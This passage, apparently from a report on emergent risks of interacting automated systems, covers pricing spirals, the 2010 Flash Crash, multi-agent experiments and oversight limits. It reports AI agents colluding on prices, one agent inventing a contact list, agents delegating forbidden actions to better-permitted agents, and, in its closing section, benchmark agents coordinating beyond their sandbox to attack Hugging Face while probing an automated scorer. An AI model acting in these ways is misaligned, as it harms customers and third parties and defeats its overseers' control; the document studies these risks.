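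Learned systems make both methods harder to use. Engineers can list the four conditions for retard flare and test each one, but they can't write such a list for a language model's actions. An analyst can name an agent's dangerous commands and when they would do harm, but she can't tell from its design when it will issue them. Her predictions may also become outdated when the vendor updates the model, and an agent that writes its own programs can take actions missing from her diagram.

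The analyst can still look for shared quantities. Suppose one agent saves money by switching off an online shop's servers when there are few visitors, while another distributes visitors among the servers to keep the site fast. If the visitor counter wrongly shows zero, the first agent switches off one server after another, and the second moves visitors to those that remain. The site stays fast until the last few servers fail under the load. The analyst doesn't need to predict either agent's reasoning to see that both depend on spare capacity. She can have ordinary software enforce a minimum number of servers, whatever the counter shows.

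## Pricing programs and the 2010 Flash Crash: results no single program would produce

The methods that might have exposed the coupling on flight 1951 need an analyst who can list every controller and what it commands. In a market, the programs belong to different owners who keep their rules private. Because each owner supervises only their own program, nobody supervises what the programs do together.

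### Two sellers and a book about flies

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies for about a week and worked out the rules behind them.

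Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The first rule suits a seller who wants to be slightly cheaper than its rivals. Eisen guessed that bordeebook used the second because it didn't have the book. Its better reputation let it charge more than profnath, and if someone ordered, it would buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

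Each round multiplies the price by both factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rises by about 27% a round. A book that starts at $100 costs 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after *n* rounds:

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,080 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 39 | $1.07 million |

If each of two sellers sets its price by multiplying the other's by a fixed factor, prices rise without limit when the product of the two factors exceeds 1 and fall towards zero when it is below 1. If both sellers had used a factor of 0.9983, for example, the price would have halved about every 204 rounds.

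This is emergent behaviour in the strict sense. Each program changes its price only once if its rival's price is fixed. Neither owner could find a fault by testing their own rule alone, and profnath's rule is harmless against most rivals.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If the spiral started near these lower prices and each round took a day, it ran for about seven weeks before anyone stepped in. Unless one of the sellers also changed its pricing rule, the book would have passed a million dollars again 39 rounds later.

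A price ceiling in either seller's program would have stopped the spiral. If profnath had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have settled at about $254. Profnath could have set that cap without knowing that bordeebook existed.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the most famous case of programs with different owners driving a price away from any sensible value. It began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. More than 8,300 accounts traded E-minis in the hour of the crash, according to a submission from CME Group, which runs the exchange.

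In September 2010, the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to the report, the trigger was a mutual fund company selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a falling market. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

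| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of leading shares is 9.16% below the previous day's close |
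| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The E-mini fell 5.1% in the first 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's records to work out who had bought and sold. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell very often and hold little at any one time. In the three days before the crash, these accounts made up about a third of all trading.

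Such traders are middlemen who buy from someone who wants to sell now and soon pass the contract on. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. With the slower middlemen included, the total was at most 6,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 while the price was falling. The middlemen couldn't absorb that many, so other buyers were needed, and they wanted a much lower price.

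### How volume fed the selling

Tying the pace of selling to trading volume is usually careful, because high volume tends to mean many buyers. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. The program could not distinguish this from real demand, so it could respond to a shortage of buyers by selling faster.

A simplified model, with invented numbers, shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times in all before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

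0.09 × (20,000 + *m* × *S*)

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Where the program's sales settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,000 a minute |
| 5 | About 3,300 a minute |
| 10 | 18,000 a minute |
| 12 | They never settle, and eventually grow by 8% a minute |

The sales grow without limit when 0.09 × *m* exceeds 1, that is, when each contract changes hands more than about 11 times. The condition for the book was of the same kind. The loop can do harm well below that threshold, because raising *m* from 5 to 10 makes the program sell more than five times as fast.

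The published figures suggest that the real loop amplified the selling but didn't run away. The program sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall, less than many accounts of the crash imply. Over the same minutes, institutions and others building large short positions, a group that includes the fund, often sold more than 5,000 a minute, and 10,000 to 20,000 near the bottom. Much of the pressure therefore came from other sellers. However, an average over 13 minutes can hide a much faster loop in the last few seconds, when the fast traders were exchanging contracts most intensely.

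### Who or what caused the crash?

CME Group rejected the emphasis on the fund's order, replying that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in E-minis. That percentage is a poor measure of the order's effect, because volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The order was for 75,000 contracts, 12.5 times the 6,000 that the middlemen were prepared to hold.

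The staff report has a better argument for blaming the way the fund sold. The fund had earlier sold a similar number of contracts, partly by hand and taking the price into account. That sale took more than five hours and there was no crash. On 6 May the program finished in about twenty minutes. Traders were also far more nervous that day because of bad news about European debt, so the comparison doesn't show that a slower sale would have been harmless.

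In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When only a few contracts are left at the best price, a fast trader often takes them just before slower traders can, then offers to trade at the next price. On a calm day this moves the price slightly sooner than it would have moved anyway, but in a falling market it speeds up the fall. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, nearly twice the number that buyers were still offering to take when the price was lowest.

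In the abstract of the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues instead emphasize that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. They compared the traders' holdings with the price second by second and found the same statistical relationship during the fall as on the previous three days.

The two versions are compatible, although people sometimes read this finding as clearing the traders of blame. A trading rule that does little harm when there are many buyers can do great harm when there are hardly any. The finding is the best evidence that the crash was emergent, because the traders followed their usual rules and the result was very different. If they had panicked or their software had broken, the crash would have been partly an ordinary malfunction.

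Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused a third suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. He had used a program that placed very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that they stayed visible but almost never led to a trade. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. On 6 May his orders came to between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all sell offers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

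An admission in a settlement is weak evidence of how much Sarao's orders mattered. He cancelled them at 2:40, five minutes before the E-mini reached its lowest point, and most of the fall in the Dow came after 2:42. The CFTC alleged that he had used the program on more than 400 trading days, only one of which had a crash like this. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that academics Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They blamed the state of the market and the way the large order was carried out.

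Even if Sarao's false orders did trigger the crash, they could have done so only because other people's programs reacted to them. The crash would then have begun with one person's deliberate act, but its size would still have depended on how the programs affected one another. The sensor fault on flight 1951 was a similar trigger, though an accidental one.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer a different kind of explanation. Traders called arbitrageurs normally buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices in different markets close together and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this trading broke down before the crash, so the fund could sell only to buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the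 shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

On this account, the trouble came from a missing connection, which complicates the idea that cutting the connections between interacting systems makes them safe. A connection can spread trouble, spread the load or, like arbitrage, do both. Arbitrage had initially carried the selling from the E-mini into ordinary shares.

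In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence supports him. The fund had sold as much before, the fast traders followed the same rules every day, and Sarao spoofed for years, so none of these was enough by itself to cause the crash. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both have parts that interact in complicated ways with little slack. The comparison helps explain why an ordinary order could have such a large effect, but it fits all the rival explanations, so it can't show which is right.

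### Five seconds without trading

The fall in the E-mini ended with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. CME's version halts trading when orders waiting to be triggered by a price change would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent, at once. For five seconds, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then calculates a single opening price from all the orders, as it does each morning.

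The rule would have worked the same way whether the cause was the fund's order, the fast traders' loop, Sarao's spoofing or something nobody had thought of. This makes circuit breakers attractive for programs with different owners, because nobody needs to see the other programs' rules or find out in five seconds what is going wrong.

CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with giving people time to bring back the missing buy orders. The price stabilised as soon as trading resumed, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Still, a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause, and the low price would have attracted buyers at some point anyway. The pause also broke the loop described above, because programs briefly had no new volume to react to.

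The pause in futures trading protected only the futures market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent. Dealers who had to quote a price but didn't want to trade had entered absurd ones, known as stub quotes, and these were all that remained once the real quotes were gone. Many of the sellers were ordinary savers who had left instructions to sell if the price fell.

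The circuit breaker for the whole stock market required a 10% fall in the Dow, but the Dow fell only 9.16%, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate. Under the rules at the time, even a 10% fall wouldn't have halted trading that late in the afternoon. Within weeks, the exchanges proposed five-minute trading pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500 (Schapiro, 2010).

Such pauses can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015, circuit breakers halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Traders can keep such a fund's price in line with its contents only if both are trading. Because so many were halted at different moments, some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The halts had broken the link between the funds and their shares, and Menkveld and Yueshen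 blame the 2010 crash on the loss of a similar link.

A circuit breaker can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent, if people hurry to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Because the thresholds were so close together, people had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first pause ended. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then dropped the scheme. In the United States, a 7% fall halts trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020 without a comparable rush. The thresholds there are further apart, and the market closes for the day only after a 20% fall.

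Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses with a coordinated reopening. The evidence fits this advice, at least for loops that run in seconds. A longer halt gives people time to think, but it also blocks people who need to sell for other reasons and leaves everyone unsure what their holdings are worth.

This approach works for other automated systems only if stopping is safe. A market can pause for five seconds with little harm. Waymo's cars also stopped in uncertain situations, but during the San Francisco blackout the stopped cars blocked the streets. An aircraft on its final approach can't pause. For systems like these, a breaker has to switch to a simple behaviour that remains safe, which is much harder to design than a halt.

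### Language models that set prices

The programs of 2010 and 2011 followed rules that a person had written. A seller can now ask a language model to set prices, and researchers have begun to test what happens when two or more such models compete. They have looked mainly for collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level. Sellers can collude explicitly, by agreeing on a price, or tacitly, when each learns to keep its price high without an agreement.

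An invented example shows how tacit collusion can last. Two sellers each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts the other earns $150 for one day, but then the other cuts its price too and both earn $60. The undercutter gains $50 on the first day and loses $40 every day after that, so by the third day it is worse off than if it had kept its price high. Two sellers who expect this response may both keep the price high without communicating.

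In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 compete in a simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, each model received past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself, then chose a price. The models couldn't communicate and their instructions didn't mention collusion, but they settled on prices above the competitive level.

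The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions stated that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. A shop owner would probably regard such an instruction as harmless advice. In their notes, the models often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war, which fits the explanation in the example above. A model's written reasons don't always match what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues also changed the notes and found that the prices changed too.

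Later experiments gave the models more freedom. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models act as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models colluded more readily than others. In early 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulation in which several models each managed a vending machine and could email their competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to make as much money as possible, proposed common prices to its three rivals and raised its own when they agreed. The emails recorded this explicit collusion, but there would have been no such record for the two copies of GPT-4.

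The evidence for trading is thinner. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which models acted as different kinds of investor. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as reasonable prices. He warns that models with similar instructions may all react in the same way at once, which could make a market unstable. Their similar reactions would at first come from a shared cause rather than an interaction, but if many of them sold together, the falling price could lead others to sell. The simulation shows that this is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely it is in a market with thousands of different traders.

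Collusion may be harder for an operator to notice than a runaway price. A price of $23 million for a book about flies is obviously too high, but a seller whose agent keeps prices 15% too high sees only good profits and has no reason to look further. A circuit breaker wouldn't help, because it reacts to sudden movements and these prices hardly move. The higher prices harm customers, who can't see either program.

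Collusion is easier in the simulated markets than in real ones because there are only a few sellers, no new sellers can enter, and demand follows a fixed formula. In many of the experiments, the sellers also run on the same model. Two copies may choose similar prices because they have the same training, even if neither has learned to respond to the other, so the result might not hold for models from different companies.

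The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where simpler pricing programs became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose at stations that had local competitors but not at those that had none. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted a program. This suggests that the gain came from the interaction of the programs, since a program that was merely better at setting prices should also have helped a station with no competitor or with one that priced by hand. The stations didn't announce when they switched to a program, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each one set its prices.

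## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, language models competed. Companies can also combine several agents on one task, hoping they will do it better than one could. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that this was still rare at the businesses they consulted, except in coding tools whose main agent starts helpers for parts of a job. Researchers have tested such groups more extensively, though mostly without a human supervisor.

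### Ways to combine agents

Suppose an analyst is assessing a merger. She uses one agent to search the news, one to read the companies' filings and one to work out the effects on operations. She can combine them in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Where the analyst stands |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and a program joins their reports | Compares the reports, or reads the joined one |
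| Chain | Each passes its output to the next | At the end, or at a checkpoint between two agents |
| Coordinating agent | One agent divides the work, checks the results and writes the answer | Deals mainly with the coordinating agent |
| Free discussion | The agents message each other until they agree or run out of rounds | Reads the conclusion, or a long transcript |

A coordinating agent lets the analyst deal with one agent instead of three, much as a swarm commander deals with a play instead of eleven robots. But she sees the other agents' work only through the coordinator's summary. If she stops the coordinator, the agents below it may keep running, so Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting it down automatically stop them too.

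How agents are arranged affects how much there is to check. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted the turns (steps of reasoning and response) that agents took per task. A single agent averaged 7 turns, independent agents 11, agents in discussion 26, agents with a coordinator 28, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and some discussion 44. An analyst reading every turn would therefore have about four times as many to read with a coordinator as with a single agent.

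### When a group does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a set of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had the same tools and instructions in every arrangement. The experiment did not include chains. The changes in this table are relative to the success rate of one agent.

| Type of task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
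|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (discussion) | −35% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (discussion) | −11% (independent) |

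Across all tasks and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. Groups did well at financial analysis because agents could study different sources in parallel. In the video game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the object in three turns. A group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and spent much of its effort on messages.

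Kim and colleagues conclude that groups of agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their stricter checks did not clearly support the term that represents this effect in their model. The checks did support the effect of the single agent's score itself, which mainly means that groups also do well on tasks that are easy for a single agent. The 45% rule is still a useful rule of thumb, since it fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

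The gains may also come partly from extra computation. Kim and colleagues say they gave groups and single agents equal budgets. But groups with a coordinator had almost the same average success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), which implies they used about three times as many tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents and groups with fixed reasoning budgets on questions that require facts from several documents. A single agent matched or beat five kinds of group, unless it had trouble using all the text it was given.

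Groups are probably less worthwhile with newer models. The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Single agents have improved since then, so fewer of these tasks are likely to remain below the 45% mark. The ranking of arrangements may hold up better. When Kim and colleagues tried newer models on web research, their predictions for groups were off by about six percentage points on average, which is encouraging but covers only one of the six benchmarks.

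### How groups fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 200 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their classification is widely used. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 41.8% of the failures came from problems in the specification, such as unclear instructions or roles, 36.9% from misalignment between agents, and 21.3% from missing or poor checks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to more than 1,600 records.

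A breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to "misalignment between agents", but much of this category consists of errors that an agent working alone could also make. Actions that contradicted the agent's own reasoning account for 13.2 percentage points, and drifting off task accounts for 7.4. Only ignoring another agent's input (1.9 points) and withholding information from another agent (0.8) clearly require a second agent. On these figures, groups fail mostly through ordinary errors that go uncaught.

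Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't prevent failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Some of the failures they described persist. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one group in which mutual criticism silenced a correct minority. In another, a chain of agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast because no later agent checked it. These individual cases don't show how often newer models fail this way.

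Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each arrangement amplifies errors, at 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. For these figures, they used the agents' written records to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Failure rates differed much less, at 63% of tasks for independent groups, 54% for groups with a coordinator and 53% for one agent. Even as an estimate of extra work, 17.2 is puzzling, because independent agents don't exchange messages, had no coordination failures by the experimenters' own count, and took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

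The independent groups also had an unusually weak way of combining their work, because the program joined their reports without comparing them or taking a vote. Voting might have helped, but less than it would if models made their errors independently. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

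### When an error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error in a group like an infection. In a simple version of its model, every agent hears from *k* others. In each round, a mistaken agent passes its error to each listener with probability *β*, and a mistaken agent recovers with probability *δ*. While few agents are mistaken, their number changes each round by a factor of

1 − *δ* + *βk*

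so the error spreads if *βk* is greater than *δ*. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.3. If each agent hears from two others, the number of mistaken agents shrinks by 10% a round. If each hears from five, it grows by 20%, although the agents are no more gullible than before. The runaway book price and the selling loop in the Flash Crash had thresholds of the same kind.

In the paper's experiments, errors spread quickly when they passed through a central agent and more slowly in decentralised groups. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who found that groups with a coordinator contained errors better than discussions did. The findings may differ because a central agent that checks each result before using it can stop an error, while one that only passes results on sends the error to everyone. A designer can test whether a coordinator checks results by planting errors in the reports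 it receives.

Agents can also spread an error through the files they share. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

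As on flight 1951, a single fault started the problem, and the links between the systems made it much worse. Repeating the claim in the chat might have had less effect, because a file looks like independent evidence. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the problem.

### Conventions and biases that no agent has alone

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied group behaviour that, unlike the AI Village case, didn't begin with an identifiable agent's mistake. They repeatedly paired up agents and had both choose a name from a list, rewarding them if the names matched. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds. The populations still settled on a shared name, and they favoured some names even when individual agents had shown no preference. A committed minority of agents could also switch a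 population to a different name.

An invented example shows how unbiased agents can produce a biased group. In each round, a hundred agents are paired and compare their choice of two names, A and B. Each agent's first choice is A or B with equal probability. If a pair's names match, both agents keep their name. If they don't, each agent chooses again and picks A 60% of the time, which raises the average number of agents using A in that pair from 1 to 1.2. In the first round about 25 of the 50 pairs don't match, so the number of agents using A rises from 50 to about 55. After 11 rounds it is about 91.

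A tester who asked each agent once for a name would find no bias. She could find a bias by testing a single agent right after a mismatch, but only if she knew to check that situation.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* argues that such results cannot be distinguished, by observation alone, from models repeating what they read in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defend their findings but agree that more work is needed. The objection matters for the claim that agents invent conventions much as people do, but it matters less to someone supervising a group, because a test of each agent's first choice would miss the bias whatever its source.

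### Measuring what only the group reveals

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured coordination by looking for information that is present in a group but not in any individual member. For example, if two agents each choose "high" or "low" at random and the group succeeds only when their choices differ, the two choices together determine whether the group succeeds, but neither choice alone helps predict it.

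| Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Failure |
| Low | High | Success |
| High | Low | Success |
| High | High | Failure |

If you know only A's choice or only B's, the chance of success is still 50%, but if you know both, you know the result with certainty. In information theory, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains one bit of information, so each agent's choice alone provides 0 bits about the result and the two together provide 1. This extra information is called synergy.

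Now suppose both agents always make the same choice, and the group succeeds when they choose "high". Either agent's choice is enough to predict the result, and the other adds nothing. This overlap is called redundancy. In general:

information from both = information only A has + information only B has + redundancy + synergy

In the first example, the one bit is all synergy. In the second, it is all redundancy.

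Synergy can appear without coordination. The agents in the table could each be tossing a coin in a separate room and still show synergy, because it comes from the rule for success. Riedl therefore used the agents' current guesses to predict what the group would do next, and compared the scores with those from data shuffled so that the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses no longer lined up. If the real data score no higher than the shuffled data, there is no evidence of coordination.

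Riedl's agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to equal a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 100 and all ten guess 8, the sum is 80. If each agent then adds 4, the sum rises to 120, and if each subtracts 4 in the next round, it falls back to 80. To escape this cycle, the agents have to respond differently from one another.

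Riedl tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had individual personalities, and in the third, they had personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the guesses of sets of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the third. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions, but groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high. Riedl interprets this to mean that a good group needs a shared aim as well as different roles.

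The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The measure may therefore be informative about groups in general, but an operator can't yet use it to determine whether her own three agents are coordinating. Riedl acknowledges that the game also doesn't show that groups are better than single agents. A single agent could easily find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

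Groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B model mostly failed to escape the cycle, while three more capable models did about as well as GPT-4.1. One of these, the reasoning model Qwen3, had a new problem in which some agents got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with the group's confusing feedback. Using models that reason for longer may therefore prevent some group failures but cause others.

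### What testing each agent alone can establish

Tests of individual agents provide a baseline for judging the group. If three agents each fail independently on 2% of tasks, about 5.9% of tasks will have at least one failure (1 − 0.98³). If 15% of the group's tasks have a failure, something about the combination is adding failures.

An agent that is unable to do something when tested alone may still get it done in a group. For example, a checkout agent without permission to delete files can ask an upgrade agent that has permission to delete them. Reid and colleagues call this the "confused deputy" problem. They recommend checking the authority for every sensitive action when an agent takes it, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that a person approved the action.

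Reid and colleagues conclude that a group of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe, and that organisations should test the whole system over many rounds. They suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment, then adding agents and permissions gradually. Testers should also plant faults where agents exchange work, such as a missing reply or a corrupted result, and check whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse.

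*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 240 documented testing practices. The review found that established methods rely on several assumptions, including that testers can describe a system's possible behaviour in advance, that the system stays the same after the test, and that results for the parts apply to the whole. All of these assumptions are less reliable for AI agents. For example, an agent with a memory may behave differently a week after its test even if nobody has updated it.

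One proposal is to replace the broad claim that a system is safe with narrower ones. A military might claim that a group works within a defined type of mission, that software enforces certain limits, and that testers have measured how much the group's behaviour varies between runs. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry condition and someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This seems sensible, though it makes approval a continuing job that needs staff and time also needed for other work.

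### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act too fast, or do too much, for people to check their work properly. Reviewers then become less likely to catch mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, and this can continue for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong.

Saturation can be harder for a manager to spot than the backlog in the San Francisco blackout. A remote assistant who falls behind has a growing queue, but a saturated reviewer may have a shorter queue than an attentive one, because approving everything is quick. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long reviewers look at each item and how many planted errors they catch, as well as how long requests wait.

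Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum review load per person. If the agents exceed it, the organisation should slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers should have the authority to stop agents and undo their work. Like Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, Reid and colleagues would leave routine checks to software and have people keep practising. These recommendations are reasonable, and the planted errors would show whether they are working. But slowing the agents down helps only where waiting is safe, and it wasn't safe for Waymo's cars.

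### Testing the agents and the operator together

A full test would include the operator. If the three systems on the night-shift desk were AI agents, an experimenter could vary whether they run on the same model, whether they can affect each other, and whether each one asks before acting.

| Comparison | What a difference might indicate |
|---|---|
| Each agent alone, or all three with the links between them cut | Competition for the operator's attention, or a shared cause |
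| Links cut, or links intact | Effects of the agents on each other |
| Same model, or different models | Shared blind spots |
| Similar levels of automation, or mixed levels | Mode errors, or time lost in switching |

Three agents with two possible levels of automation each give eight combinations. Two options for the model and two for the links bring the total to 32. Every combination needs repeated runs because an agent can behave differently each time from the same starting point. Twenty half-hour sessions per combination would take 320 hours of operators' time. The experimenter could save much of this time by first running all the combinations with software in place of the operator, then using people only for those where the group's behaviour changed most.

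Some planted faults should be visible in one agent's output, and others only to someone who compares two agents. The experimenter would record which faults the operator caught, how quickly, and how much effort each agent required of the operator. The group's output and the operator's awareness of the group need separate scores, because the output could pass a test even though the operator had lost track of the group.

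The experiments by Kim and colleagues, Ashery and colleagues and Riedl had no human supervisor, so they can't show how an operator would cope with these groups. Richard and colleagues also leave supervision out of their detailed assessment. Their reasons are that assessing it requires experiments with people, which their review didn't cover, and that nobody can judge whether an operator trusts a system appropriately without knowing how reliable the system is.

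Ruff and Calhoun varied levels of automation and measured the operator, but they did not use separate AI agents that could respond to each other. Their comparison of similar and mixed levels would also work with the eight combinations here.

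## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: many agents acting together

Researchers assembled the groups in those experiments, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed by accident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had intended every AI agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of the agents began exchanging messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

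OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a research group that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It presented the findings of three outside researchers, one of them from another research group, Redwood Research, who had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

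### What the agents wanted

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its products have.

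Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents explored their surroundings, noticed other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages, and left messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

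Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to work out the flags, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their method. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's data.

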